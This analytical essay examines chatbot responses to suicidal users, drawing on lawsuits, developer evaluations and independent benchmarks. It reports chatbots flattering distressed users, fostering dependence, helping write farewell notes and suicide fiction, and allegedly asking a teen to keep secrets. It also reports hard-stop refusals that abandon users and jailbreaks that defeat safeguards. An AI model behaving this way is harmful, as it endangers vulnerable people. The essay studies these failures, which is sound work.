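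### Nobody answers for the conversation

A general-purpose chatbot lacks a clinician's license and duty of care, as well as a crisis line's supervisors and procedure for sending help. suicide.ca points out that its counselors know when to involve the parents of a child at risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* cites NBC News for Maria Raine's same complaint about ChatGPT: "It knows that he's suicidal with a plan, and it doesn't do anything."

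Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs a human who is trained in suicide risk assessment and can connect them to care. If she is right, improving a chatbot's wording won't meet that need. Opponents can add that therapy-like behavior makes the problem worse, because a long counseling relationship gives a chatbot many more chances to make a mistake that no supervisor will see.

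The best reply is that accountability helps only if the person is talking to someone accountable. Gatekeepers have neither a license nor a supervisor. Rottenberg had a therapist with full professional duties, but the therapist could not act on what she never told them. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues showed that the power to intervene also puts some people off. Giving a chatbot company that power would mean letting its staff read some of people's most private conversations, a problem eWeek also raises.

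The argument that chatbots fill an unavoidable gap is stronger for a single night's crisis than for months of counseling. In an emergency, unsupervised help may be the only help available. Over several months, the user has had time to find a person to confide in, and the company has had time to notice and arrange some oversight. If the company has arranged none, its claim that the gap is unavoidable is much weaker.

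### The counselor's manner and the counselor's skill

People judge a helper partly by how the helper talks. A language model can learn the warm tone and reflective phrases of counseling from text, and a user in distress has little way to check whether there is any skill behind them. suicide.ca warns that users naturally attribute human qualities to a chatbot and trust it as they might a friend or counselor. This trust can lead them to ask it for decisions that belong to a prescriber who knows the patient's history, as Rottenberg did when she asked Harry about medication.

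Training could make this worse. If a developer teaches a model to sound like an excellent counselor but improves its judgment only slightly, users will rely on it more, including in the hardest cases, where poor judgment does the most harm. The open model in the study by Judd and colleagues roughly fit this description, as it was warm but often unspecific. Common Sense Media found something similar in Claude, which could sound authoritative enough, especially with web search on, to discourage a teenager from seeking professional care.

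Supporters of training can answer that a developer controls how the chatbot presents itself as well as what it can do. When one of Common Sense Media's testers called Claude a close friend, it explained why it could not be one and asked whether there were people in the tester's life who could. A developer could likewise train a model to turn down the role of "Harry, your personal therapist" and still talk to the person who asked for it. This rule would be much narrower than a ban on counseling skills, and it would have applied directly to Rottenberg's case. It would not remove the problem, because people may trust a chatbot that seems to listen well even if it doesn't call itself a therapist.

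### A product that aims to please

Good counselors sometimes disagree with their clients. Reiley told NPR that a therapist would have challenged her daughter's self-destructive descriptions of herself and asked what she had done to deserve such a harsh sentence. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, meaning they agree with or please users when they should not. One cause is that developers tune models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them.

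Wright also told NPR that the business model behind general-purpose chatbots is to keep people engaged for as long as possible, and that their makers design them to be flattering and humanlike for that purpose. Validating the pain of someone who feels worthless can be kind, but validating the conclusion they draw from it can be dangerous. A system that developers reward for pleasing people may not distinguish between the two.

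OpenAI says that its goal is not to hold people's attention and that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. Outsiders can't check this from a company statement, and the Raine family's lawyers dispute it. But developers can train models to be less sycophantic. When one of Common Sense Media's testers described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help, Claude named the situation directly and said it would not keep engaging. A developer that trained its models on crisis work would presumably train them to be this firm, so the conflict of aims is a stronger objection to chatbots that have had no such training.

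It is also hard to tell when support becomes engagement for its own sake. Common Sense Media faults Claude for asking follow-up questions in the vast majority of exchanges, because it thinks a sensitive conversation should move quickly to real-world care. Judd and colleagues, however, counted an invitation to keep talking in a model's favor. The instruction at the center of the Raine complaint, that the assistant should not quit the conversation, is close to what critics of the hard stop ask for. A crisis counselor also stays on the line, but would never discuss methods or ask the caller to keep a secret. If the family's account is accurate, what ChatGPT said was worse than its staying in the conversation.

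### Telling the chatbot and no one else

Confiding in someone brings relief, and a person who gets that relief from a chatbot may feel less need to tell anyone else. To relatives, the person then seems to be coping. This is Reiley's theory of her daughter's death, and it is the most serious argument against chatbots as confidants because it applies even when every reply is good. A chatbot that responded better than Harry might have left her family just as unaware. eWeek reported that Adam Raine told ChatGPT it was the only one who knew of his suicide attempts, and that it thanked him for his trust.

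Yet people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. Insel, citing a somewhat dated National Academy of Sciences report, writes that roughly half of people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder at the time, and that most of those who die deny suicidal intent when a clinician asks. Without ChatGPT, Rottenberg might have told her therapist or nobody at all. According to OpenAI, Adam Raine said he had reached out to people and they had ignored him, which also complicates the theory.

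A ban on counseling would not stop people from confiding in chatbots either, and Whiteside herself wanted the chatbot to do more. She thought it should have told Rottenberg that many people have been through the same thing and found someone they could trust, and helped her find a way to talk to her therapist or parents. A chatbot that did this consistently might reduce concealment. The two cases cannot show whether people who confide in chatbots go on to withdraw from others, which is a question for studies of dependence.

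### Leaving the work to purpose-built products

Insel objects to general-purpose chatbots offering psychological support, which he compares in MindSite News to asking a Swiss Army knife to perform surgery. He prefers purpose-built mental-health chatbots such as Ash, Therabot and Flourish. The maker of such a product can test it for that one purpose and tell users clearly what it is for. A company whose chatbot also writes code and plans vacations has to balance each safety measure against all the chatbot's other uses.

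His figures come from Slingshot, the company that makes Ash, which compared it with three versions of ChatGPT. All of them did well on direct questions about suicide. Slingshot also used subtler prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate about suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. On these, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time and Ash 6%. With jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get around the safeguards, Ash's rate rose to 12%, still far below the others.

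Slingshot also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A language model judge flagged 800 as high-risk. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the rest. They considered 80 truly high-risk and judged Ash's response appropriate in 77. Insel reports this as three failures in 800, or 0.38%. That denominator is too large, because it includes 264 conversations that the clinicians did not consider high-risk. Even if all 456 that the classifier caught were genuine, there were only 536 high-risk conversations, and the classifier missed 15% of them. The model responded appropriately to nearly all of those without the classifier's help, which supports training the model itself. As Insel acknowledges, the figures also leave out any dangerous conversations that the judge failed to flag.

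A company's tests of its own product against its competitors' deserve some suspicion, even when the company publishes them. These tests also mostly measured whether a chatbot avoids harmful answers, and a chatbot could score perfectly by refusing everything. They provide little evidence about whether Ash helps a suicidal person. Insel himself calls the evidence on effectiveness "thin."

Better performance by a specialized product doesn't show that a general-purpose one can't learn the same behavior. The experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that good instructions alone can greatly improve how general models behave. Insel's analogy also fits long-term therapy better than crisis intervention, which is closer to first aid than to surgery.

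Purpose-built products also have a practical drawback, because someone has to choose one, usually before the crisis. A person already talking to ChatGPT would have to stop, find another app, and start over. Insel suggests that chatbots may turn out to be "the front door to the mental health system," where people go first and where somebody might notice their distress early. A great many people already go to a general-purpose chatbot first.

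## The case for a limited role: recognize, steady and hand over

A developer could train a model for a limited role between the hard stop and the chatbot therapist. The chatbot would notice that someone may be suicidal, ask about it, help them through the next few hours and get another person involved. QPR courses train teachers and coaches to do roughly the same.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a model in which a person reaches psychiatric care by recognizing that something is wrong, telling somebody, getting a referral and then getting access to treatment. People drop out at every stage, and by some counts more than half of those with a mental health condition never seek treatment. Someone who types a suicidal thought to a chatbot has, in a way, already taken the first two steps, and the next is the referral, which is the step gatekeepers work on.

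Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's log for NPR, told *Psychiatric Times* that chatbots should act less like therapists and "more like bridges" (Frances, 2025, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*). In her account, a suicidal crisis narrows a person's attention until escape from pain seems the only way out. The person doesn't realize that the urge will probably be weaker in a few days or even a few hours, so the helper's first task is to get them through that time. A helper can teach Stop, Drop, and Roll, a routine from Whiteside's nonprofit, without knowing why the person wants to die. The person stops anything that adds to the danger, including planning and drinking; drops into something calming, such as paced breathing; and rolls back toward another person or a healthy distraction.

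Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) set out a more detailed version in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*. They model the chatbot on community helpers, also called gatekeepers, and quote an early description of that tradition as "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure." The idea was to find the paths that troubled people in a community already took and work along them. A chatbot might therefore suggest a peer-support group, a telehealth appointment, an LGBTQ+ support line, help with housing or a crisis number, depending on what the person would actually do.

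The paper argues for a limited role but reports no test of a chatbot built this way. Seven of its 14 authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the writing, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. The paper also suggests shielding developers from liability if they can show that they follow agreed guidelines, which would suit Microsoft. None of this makes the proposal wrong, but outsiders should test it before anyone relies on it.

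### What the role includes and leaves out

Taken together, these proposals would have a developer train six behaviors:

- asking directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and whether they might act on it soon;
- staying in the conversation before and during a referral;
- calming the person, with something as simple as a breathing exercise;
- helping to write a first safety plan, if the person is open to it;
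- rehearsing contact with someone, such as a text to a sister or the start of a call to a crisis line;
- stating limits, including that the chatbot is a machine, what happens to the conversation, and that trained people are more reliable.

Chatbots are particularly well suited to helping someone rehearse asking for help. A person who is afraid of being a burden may know whom to call but not how to begin, and language models are good at drafting a first sentence.

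The role excludes diagnosis, ongoing treatment and assurances about risk. In its protocol for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic already states that it does not intend Claude to diagnose, provide therapy or recommend treatment, but does want it to remain supportive while encouraging people to find human help.

The proposals come close to inviting chatbots to assure users that their risk is low, so such assurances need more care. Kaveladze and colleagues want the chatbot to ask about the user's level of risk and respond in proportion to it. Whiteside wants it to find out first whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go. A chatbot could follow the 988 network's rule against triage by risk by using the person's answer only to decide how urgently to involve someone else, and by never telling anyone that they sound safe.

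Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents. They think younger children need stricter safeguards and less freedom to steer the conversation.

### One message, three replies

To illustrate the differences, suppose a nursing student has been using a chatbot to study for an exam. At one in the morning, the student writes that they have failed again, that their parents would be better off without them, and that they don't want a hotline number.

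A hard stop would read something like: "I'm sorry you're going through this. I can't continue this conversation, but you can call or text 988 at any time." The reply contains nothing harmful and the number is correct, but the chatbot hasn't found out whether the student is in danger tonight. It has offered only the hotline, which the student had just turned down.

In the limited role, the chatbot keeps its first reply short and ends with a question: "That sounds like an awful night. When you say they'd be better off without you, are you thinking about killing yourself?" Suppose the student says yes, on and off since the spring, but with no plan to do anything tonight. The chatbot thanks them for being direct. It says it is an AI and can't tell how safe they are or check on them tomorrow, then asks who could be with them for a while. The student has a roommate asleep next door but doesn't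 know what to say to them. The chatbot suggests "I'm having a really bad night and I don't want to be alone," and the student rewrites it.

The student and the chatbot then briefly list what usually sets the thoughts off, what has helped before, whether the roommate should look after anything in the apartment for now, and whom to contact if the roommate doesn't wake up. The chatbot now mentions 988 as a number the student can text and explains when it would be useful. The conversation ends when the student, who has supplied most of the plan, goes to knock on the roommate's door.

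A chatbot doing open-ended counseling might ask the same first question, get the same answer, and then ask when the student started to feel that their parents' love depended on results. They talk for an hour, and some of what the chatbot says is perceptive. It says that this sounds like depression, suggests a daily exercise for challenging self-critical thoughts, remarks that the student seems much safer now, and invites them to continue tomorrow. A therapist with a duty of care and a second appointment scheduled could do good work this way. The chatbot has made a diagnosis, started a treatment and given an assurance about risk, but the student has not woken the roommate.

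The counseling reply is at least as warm as the limited one, and a student might well prefer it. Scoring the replies only on empathy would not capture the difference between them.

### How OpenAI trains and tests its models

In the October 2025 account that gave the 0.15% estimate, OpenAI described five steps for training ChatGPT for such conversations. The company defines the kinds of harm, starts measuring them, reviews its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and the product, and measures again. It writes the definitions into detailed guides called taxonomies, which explain how to recognize a sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. OpenAI uses these guides to teach the model and track its performance.

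More than 170 clinicians from a pool of nearly 300 contributed. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated the replies of different models or gave general advice. In general, a developer can train a model to imitate ideal replies or use them as a standard for scoring the model's own replies. OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, to make some goals more explicit, including supporting users' relationships with other people and paying closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

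The October update to GPT-5 did well on OpenAI's own measures. In automated tests on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, it was scored as 91% compliant with the desired behavior, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians also compared it with the older GPT-4o on 630 challenging examples and found 52% fewer undesired answers. That reduction is relative, so it could mean a fall from 40% of answers to 19% or from 10% to 5%. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so these results are now mostly useful as evidence that this kind of training can change a model's behavior quickly.

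High compliance scores are weaker evidence that the new behavior is right. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with about half the time for two people guessing at random. A model can therefore comply almost perfectly with OpenAI's taxonomy and still give replies that many clinicians would not choose.

Some of the company's tests also can't distinguish the limited role from a hard stop. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Sensitive Conversations*, a supplement about the same update, explains that another language model checked each reply for content the company's policies disallow, so a refusal with a phone number would presumably pass.

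OpenAI still uses a measure of this kind. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with that model in September, defines its main score as the share of cases in which the model does nothing the safety policies disallow. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations closer to a gatekeeper's first task, in which typically no single message reveals that the user may intend self-harm or violence, though the conversation as a whole can. It ran these tests with and without a system that combines warning signs from different conversations, and reports significant gains on every set.

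For users under 18, OpenAI trained Astra not to present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. When a teenager seems to need more support, the model should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher, counselor or other trusted person. Astra followed OpenAI's self-harm rules for teenagers better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The limited role has much the same aims for adults, although it is easier to train a model to encourage contact than to make sure it happens.

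### How much of Claude's behavior comes from training

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. In December 2025, the company said it defines good replies through people's feedback on how Claude should act and through data based on its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and includes guidance on handling sensitive topics.

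Anthropic ran its tests at the time without the system prompt. The newest models responded appropriately about 99% of the time to a single message that clearly indicated risk. Over whole conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's criteria included whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. In a third test, Claude had to take over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

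The 2026 results are more mixed. Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. It had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt and was working to fix them through training in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, shows how much still depended on the prompt. Company experts wrote personas with goals and tactics, and an older Claude model played them as simulated users. A conversation counted as appropriate only if Claude behaved appropriately throughout. The margins of error were 9 to 14 percentage points without the prompt and at most 9 with it.

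| Model | With claude.ai's prompt | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% | 42 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% | 63% | 27 points |
| Opus 5 | 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| Fable 5.1 | 94% | 60% | 34 points |

Without the prompt, the scores of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by well within the margin of error, so three months of further work produced no clear gain in the overall score. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so the fall from Opus 4.5's 86% may not reflect a real decline either. The prompt raised every model's score by at least 20 percentage points, and Goel and colleagues found something similar when they gave models a response protocol. Developers can apparently get much of the behavior they want by writing good instructions, but other companies that build products on Claude have to write their own. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

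Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish these from urges to self-harm without wanting to die. It also didn't promise that a crisis line would never involve emergency services. But it sometimes suggested that self-harm brings relief, validated users' fears about seeking help, and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. These replies still discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people, but a gatekeeper who agrees that helplines are frightening makes the referral harder. Anthropic changed the system prompt again, which partly solved these problems. It has since released a newer model, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

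Google's published rules were closer to the hard stop. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of policies as of February 2026, when a prompt was highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini would redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's approach, according to the same summary, combined referral to professional care with empathy and with grounding exercises, which direct attention to one's surroundings. Users in the same state could therefore get different kinds of help depending on which app they used.

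Developers set the standard in all these tests and grade themselves against it. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop in March 2026, who included staff from leading AI companies, broadly agreed that grading themselves this way is not enough for a problem of this size.

### Where steadying turns into treatment

People who want chatbots kept out of therapy can object that no firm boundary separates the limited role from therapy. Whiteside's nonprofit takes its coping skills from dialectical behavior therapy, and clinicians use safety plans with their patients. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a skilled clinician who validates a patient's pain and offers to examine the evidence for the patient's belief that they are a burden. The nursing student has just expressed the same belief. The chatbot would be using a therapist's technique if it questioned that belief, but it may seem to agree if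 it lets the remark pass.

The limited role is better defined by what a technique is for and how long the work will go on than by a list of permitted techniques. A breathing exercise that calms someone enough to wake a roommate is crisis intervention, while the same exercise in the sixth week of a program is treatment. But a user who returns in distress every night for two months may have sixty conversations that each stay within the limited role and together amount to unsupervised therapy. A chatbot can't detect this pattern without some memory of earlier conversations. Its developer also has to decide how it should respond on the fortieth night. It should probably tell the user that these conversations are not enough and that somebody else needs to know.

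Kaveladze and colleagues note that a chatbot's persona can complicate its response to a crisis. If a chatbot has spent months playing a young person's zany alien friend, an abrupt switch to the voice of a responsible helper may be jarring, but conducting a crisis intervention as an alien could be just as inappropriate. They propose that users, clinicians and people who have lived through such crises work out solutions together, which is sensible but leaves developers without an answer for now.

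Human gatekeepers also work without a sharp boundary, so their courses teach them to do a few simple things and refer the rest. A developer can do the same with the clearest exclusions. Diagnosing a disorder, advising on psychiatric drugs and telling someone that they are at low risk are all fairly easy to recognize in a transcript. A rule against advising on drugs would have covered much of what enraged Rottenberg's mother about "Harry." The boundary remains blurred for supportive conversation, so a developer will have to accept some replies that a strict reader would call counseling.

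### When the person turns down the referral

Supporters of fuller training object that the limited role depends on a handover, and some people have nobody to turn to or refuse everyone the chatbot suggests. A chatbot trained only to recognize, steady and refer may have little to offer these people after the first refusal.

Whiteside wants the chatbot to push harder toward human contact as distress rises, and to repeat each time, "I'm a machine. Real human connection matters." If someone asks it to play a therapist, she would have it decline and help them think of a person to talk to. Kaveladze and colleagues give the user more say. They would let people keep talking to the chatbot if they see it as their best option. The chatbot would make clear that human support is more reliable and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects.

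Both approaches can fail. One participant in the study by Ajmani and colleagues found that repeated reminders can become a slower version of the hard stop. When someone refuses every suggestion, an open-ended conversation is hard to distinguish from counseling. On a first night, keeping the conversation open is probably the better choice, because ending it doesn't bring in another helper.

The chatbot can stay in the conversation without exploring the person's childhood. It can ask what went wrong the last time they sought help, suggest texting instead of calling, or propose a friend instead of a service. If the person fears that a crisis line will send the police, the chatbot can explain the narrow conditions under which 988 does so without consent. That avoids both falsely promising confidentiality and amplifying the person's fears, which Anthropic's experts found Fable 5.1 tended to do.

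A crisis counselor can still offer a follow-up call to someone who refuses every referral, but a chatbot usually has to wait for the user to return. If the nursing student comes back the next afternoon with a pharmacology question, the developer must already have decided whether the chatbot should remember the night before and, if so, whether to ask about it.

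## How well current models respond to people in crisis

Independent tests are a better guide to how chatbots behave now than developers' own tests, and recent independent tests have produced broadly similar results. Current models seldom encourage suicide, and they usually detect the danger when a user states it plainly. But they often do too little in response, and they do worse when the user only hints at the danger, when it appears in a story the user asks for, or when it emerges gradually over a long conversation.

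The most detailed test is *DistressBench* (October 2026), in which Rein, Oathout and colleagues scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and model evaluations to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of every conversation, on subjects from suicide planning to grief, eating disorders and psychosis. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

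Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of about ten behaviors that a good reply should show. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from a clinician's notes. The clinicians then reworded nearly 90% of the drafted items, added many of their own, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models judge by majority vote whether the chatbot's last reply meets each item. The score is the total weight of the items the reply meets, divided by the total weight of all items.

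Suppose a rubric has four items: naming the suicidal thoughts (20 points), giving a crisis line number (15), offering a way to calm down (10) and not lecturing (5). A reply that does everything except give the number earns 35 of 50 points, or 70%. If it gave the number but lectured, it would earn 45 points, or 90%.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Model replies that clinicians had revised, or in some cases written from scratch, scored 98.7%. The clinicians could see the rubric, so their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria but not how well a counselor would do unprepared. Muse Spark 1.2 met every rubric item in 40% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2%.

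Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places, so the ranking deserves a second look. A Meta model was also one of the three judges. But when the researchers rescored the replies with judges from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the same five models came out on top in the same order. The ranking matters less here than the pattern across different kinds of behavior:

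| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State the chatbot's limits | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models are very good at restraint but much weaker at intervening. Several met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for reducing distress, the part of crisis intervention that gets someone through the next hour. Average scores rose only slightly as the danger grew, from 70.0% when the user was planning something to 71.9% when the user was already acting on it.

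The low figure for stating limits (misprinted as 83.3% in one sentence of the paper) has little effect on the overall scores. To meet these criteria, a chatbot must tell the user that it is not a clinician and cannot replace one. Nearly every rubric includes such an item because the researchers instructed the drafting model to add one, but clinicians cut its weight to about 5% of the total. Still, 22 of the 25 models met these criteria no more than 11% of the time, while Muse Spark 1.2 met 85% of them, which shows that current models can state their limits.

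### Recognizing a crisis without acting on it

Rein and colleagues also looked at what models did after recognizing a crisis. Models met every criterion for recognition in 36,337 conversations, or about two thirds of cases. In 35.3% of these, the model then missed at least one resource that the clinician had specified, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. Even Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 15.9% of the crises it recognized.

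That sounds as if chatbots leave a third of these people without help, but the gap is mostly about something milder. The researchers took a random sample of 200 conversations from it and coded what each one offered:

- 94.5% offered some route to human help at some point;
- 82% offered one in the last reply;
- 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service at some point;
- 8% offered nothing adequate to the risk the user had expressed, including 5.5% that offered no route at all.

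If the sample is representative, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of all the crises they recognized. Usually the reply suggested help that was too general, such as therapy for someone who needed another person in the room that night. In about a fifth of the sampled conversations with several messages, the chatbot suggested a route earlier but not in its last reply. The test scores only the last reply, so it counts this as a failure, although a real user could scroll up and find the suggestion.

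The models missed a specified resource in 35% of the crises they recognized, but it would be wrong to say that they failed to refer 35% of people in crisis. How well a suggested resource fits the person still matters, because a vague suggestion is easy to ignore.

### Why models leave out what clinicians want

A model might omit a crisis line because it cannot recognize when one is needed, or because its training led it to favor replies without one. These causes produce the same omission but need different remedies. Rein and colleagues tried to distinguish between them by showing models their own failed replies.

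They paired each failed reply with the clinician's version, which met the criterion the model had missed. First they asked the model which message was better to send, without revealing who wrote each one or what the criterion was. Then they showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it. They did this with 22 models on 120 of the conversations. They left one model out of the analysis because it could not reliably tell deliberately weak replies from good ones.

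The researchers weighted each missed criterion by how much it had lowered the model's score. For 85% of the lost score, the model correctly identified the reply that met the criterion but had not picked it as the better message. For only 4%, it could not tell which reply met the criterion. For most of the rest, the model preferred the clinician's reply but had not written anything similar itself.

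Models also had to give their reasons in writing. In 39% of the cases about crisis resources, they defended leaving the resource out. They did the same in 34% of the cases about steps that reduce distress and in only 5% of the cases about compassion.

The 85% figure probably overstates real disagreement about crisis care. When another model's reply that also met the criterion replaced the clinician's, models preferred the alternative to their own reply in 34% of cases, up from 10%. Some of the original preference therefore reflected how the clinicians' replies were written. Models also tended to prefer longer replies, but length can't explain everything, since they preferred their own reply in 93% of pairs of similar length.

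This suggests that most models need a change in which replies are rewarded during training more than they need additional clinical knowledge. Developers would also have to choose graders carefully, because they often use language models to score practice replies. If a grading model scores a reply without a crisis line higher than one with it, and its instructions don't mention crisis lines, training will strengthen the omission.

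The preference test shows that models and the clinicians who wrote the rubrics often differ, but it can't show which reply would have kept somebody safer. Clinicians often disagree with each other about what a good reply is, and a user who has just refused a hotline may be better served by a question than by getting the number again.

Reply length further complicates the scores. For the same conversation, longer replies tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. Adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh and puts GPT-5.6 Terra first. The adjustment may overcorrect, because a safety plan takes space, but 747 words is a lot to read in the middle of a crisis. A model that asks one direct question and waits for the answer, as a counselor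 might, loses points for everything it leaves for later replies. Length does not explain the gap between recognition and action, which was 36.5% among the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% among the longest.

### Creative writing and farewell notes

Users bring chatbots tasks as well as requests for support, and sometimes the task itself is the warning sign. In August 2026, the San Francisco nonprofit Transluce published a study that included such cases. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviors. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reported that the study tested 77 model versions. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic searched real chats for patterns and gave Transluce anonymized descriptions of those patterns, but not the chats.

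A study covered in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with creative writing about suicide, farewell notes and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, a model would urge the user to seek support and then, in the same reply, supply what the user had asked for.

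Transluce considers this an improvement on older models, which more often produced the harmful content without expressing concern. A test that checks only for a crisis number would therefore pass many of these replies. ChatGPT's handling of Sophie Rottenberg's farewell note was an early example.

Requests for fiction about suicide are harder to handle than requests for a farewell note, which a chatbot can simply decline. Novelists write about suicide, and so do people trying to make sense of a death or their own past. Refusing all of them would repeat the problem of the hard stop. The model has to work out whether the story is about the user, and the clues may be several messages back. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend had shown her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for the friend, including a prediction of how Schwettmann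 might react. The presence of the user's real friends in a story is a strong clue that it is about the user, but Claude had kept writing.

### Longer conversations

Most tests stop after a few messages, but Adam Raine and Rottenberg talked to ChatGPT for months. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several messages. Models could be getting worse as a conversation goes on, but the longer conversations may also have been harder.

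For *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues built 30 simulated users by combining five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission for something risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another language model rated every turn on 13 kinds of risk, including a poor response to self-harm. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*.

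Concerning behavior tended to build up over several turns instead of appearing suddenly, so there may be no single reply that looks dangerous. It rose fastest with users who had mania or psychosis and more slowly with those who had depression. The researchers attribute this to a loop in which ordinary supportive behavior worsens the user's particular problem. In their example for depression, the user expresses hopelessness, the chatbot treats withdrawing from people as understandable, and the user feels understood and withdraws further.

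The loop would explain some of critics' fears about a chatbot that is kind and always available, but the study is weaker evidence about suicidal users. None of the five conditions was a suicidal crisis. The simulated users were also designed to pressure the chatbot, so some of the rise may reflect what they wrote. The nine models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were all from 2025 or earlier. The newer models among the nine were generally safer, except for Grok. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk and Grok 4 the highest.

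Not all models get worse as a conversation goes on. 404 Media reported on a different study, of users who showed signs of delusion, in which the safer models grew more cautious over time. A long conversation gives a model more evidence that something is wrong and more chances to go along with it. Which matters more seems to depend on the model.

The longest conversations come from a supplement to DistressBench, in which people trained to provoke failures held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The model committed at least one violation in 18 of them. The most common, in 15 conversations, was sycophancy toward a user in crisis, and the model fostered emotional dependence in ten. The testers were trying to make the model fail, half of the conversations were about psychosis, and nobody labeled individual turns, so the supplement cannot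 show how often or how early such failures happen with ordinary users. It does show that a model can follow its rules for a few messages and still break them when a user persists.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint from researchers at King's College London, argues that safety tests should follow whole conversations for this reason. Judd and colleagues found gradual withdrawal in an open model, which is another reason to do so.

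### A second test of referrals

VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, lets the conversation develop instead of fixing the user's messages in advance (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, *VERA-MH*, 2026). A language model plays 100 people, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. They also differ in age, isolation, access to care and how readily they disclose what they are thinking. The recommended test runs two conversations of up to 30 turns with each person. The simulated users can leave if they stop getting anything useful, and many left in apparent frustration.

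A second language model then judges each conversation in five areas:

- whether the chatbot detects possible risk;
- whether it asks clear questions to confirm the risk;
- whether it guides the person to human care;
- whether it is supportive without validating too much;
- whether it respects the limits of AI, for example by not making a diagnosis.

For each area, the judge asks a series of narrow questions, starting with the most serious faults. The first fault it finds determines whether the chatbot is rated potentially harmful or suboptimal, and a chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge finds none. This makes the test strict, but it also means developers can see which fault to fix. Belli and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and reported how often each model received each rating instead of giving each model one overall mark.

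In a Harvard Business School working paper this year, Kate Bentley of Spring Health, Ursula Whiteside and other researchers used VERA-MH to score ten general-purpose models. According to the summary by Rein and colleagues, the models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the person to human care.

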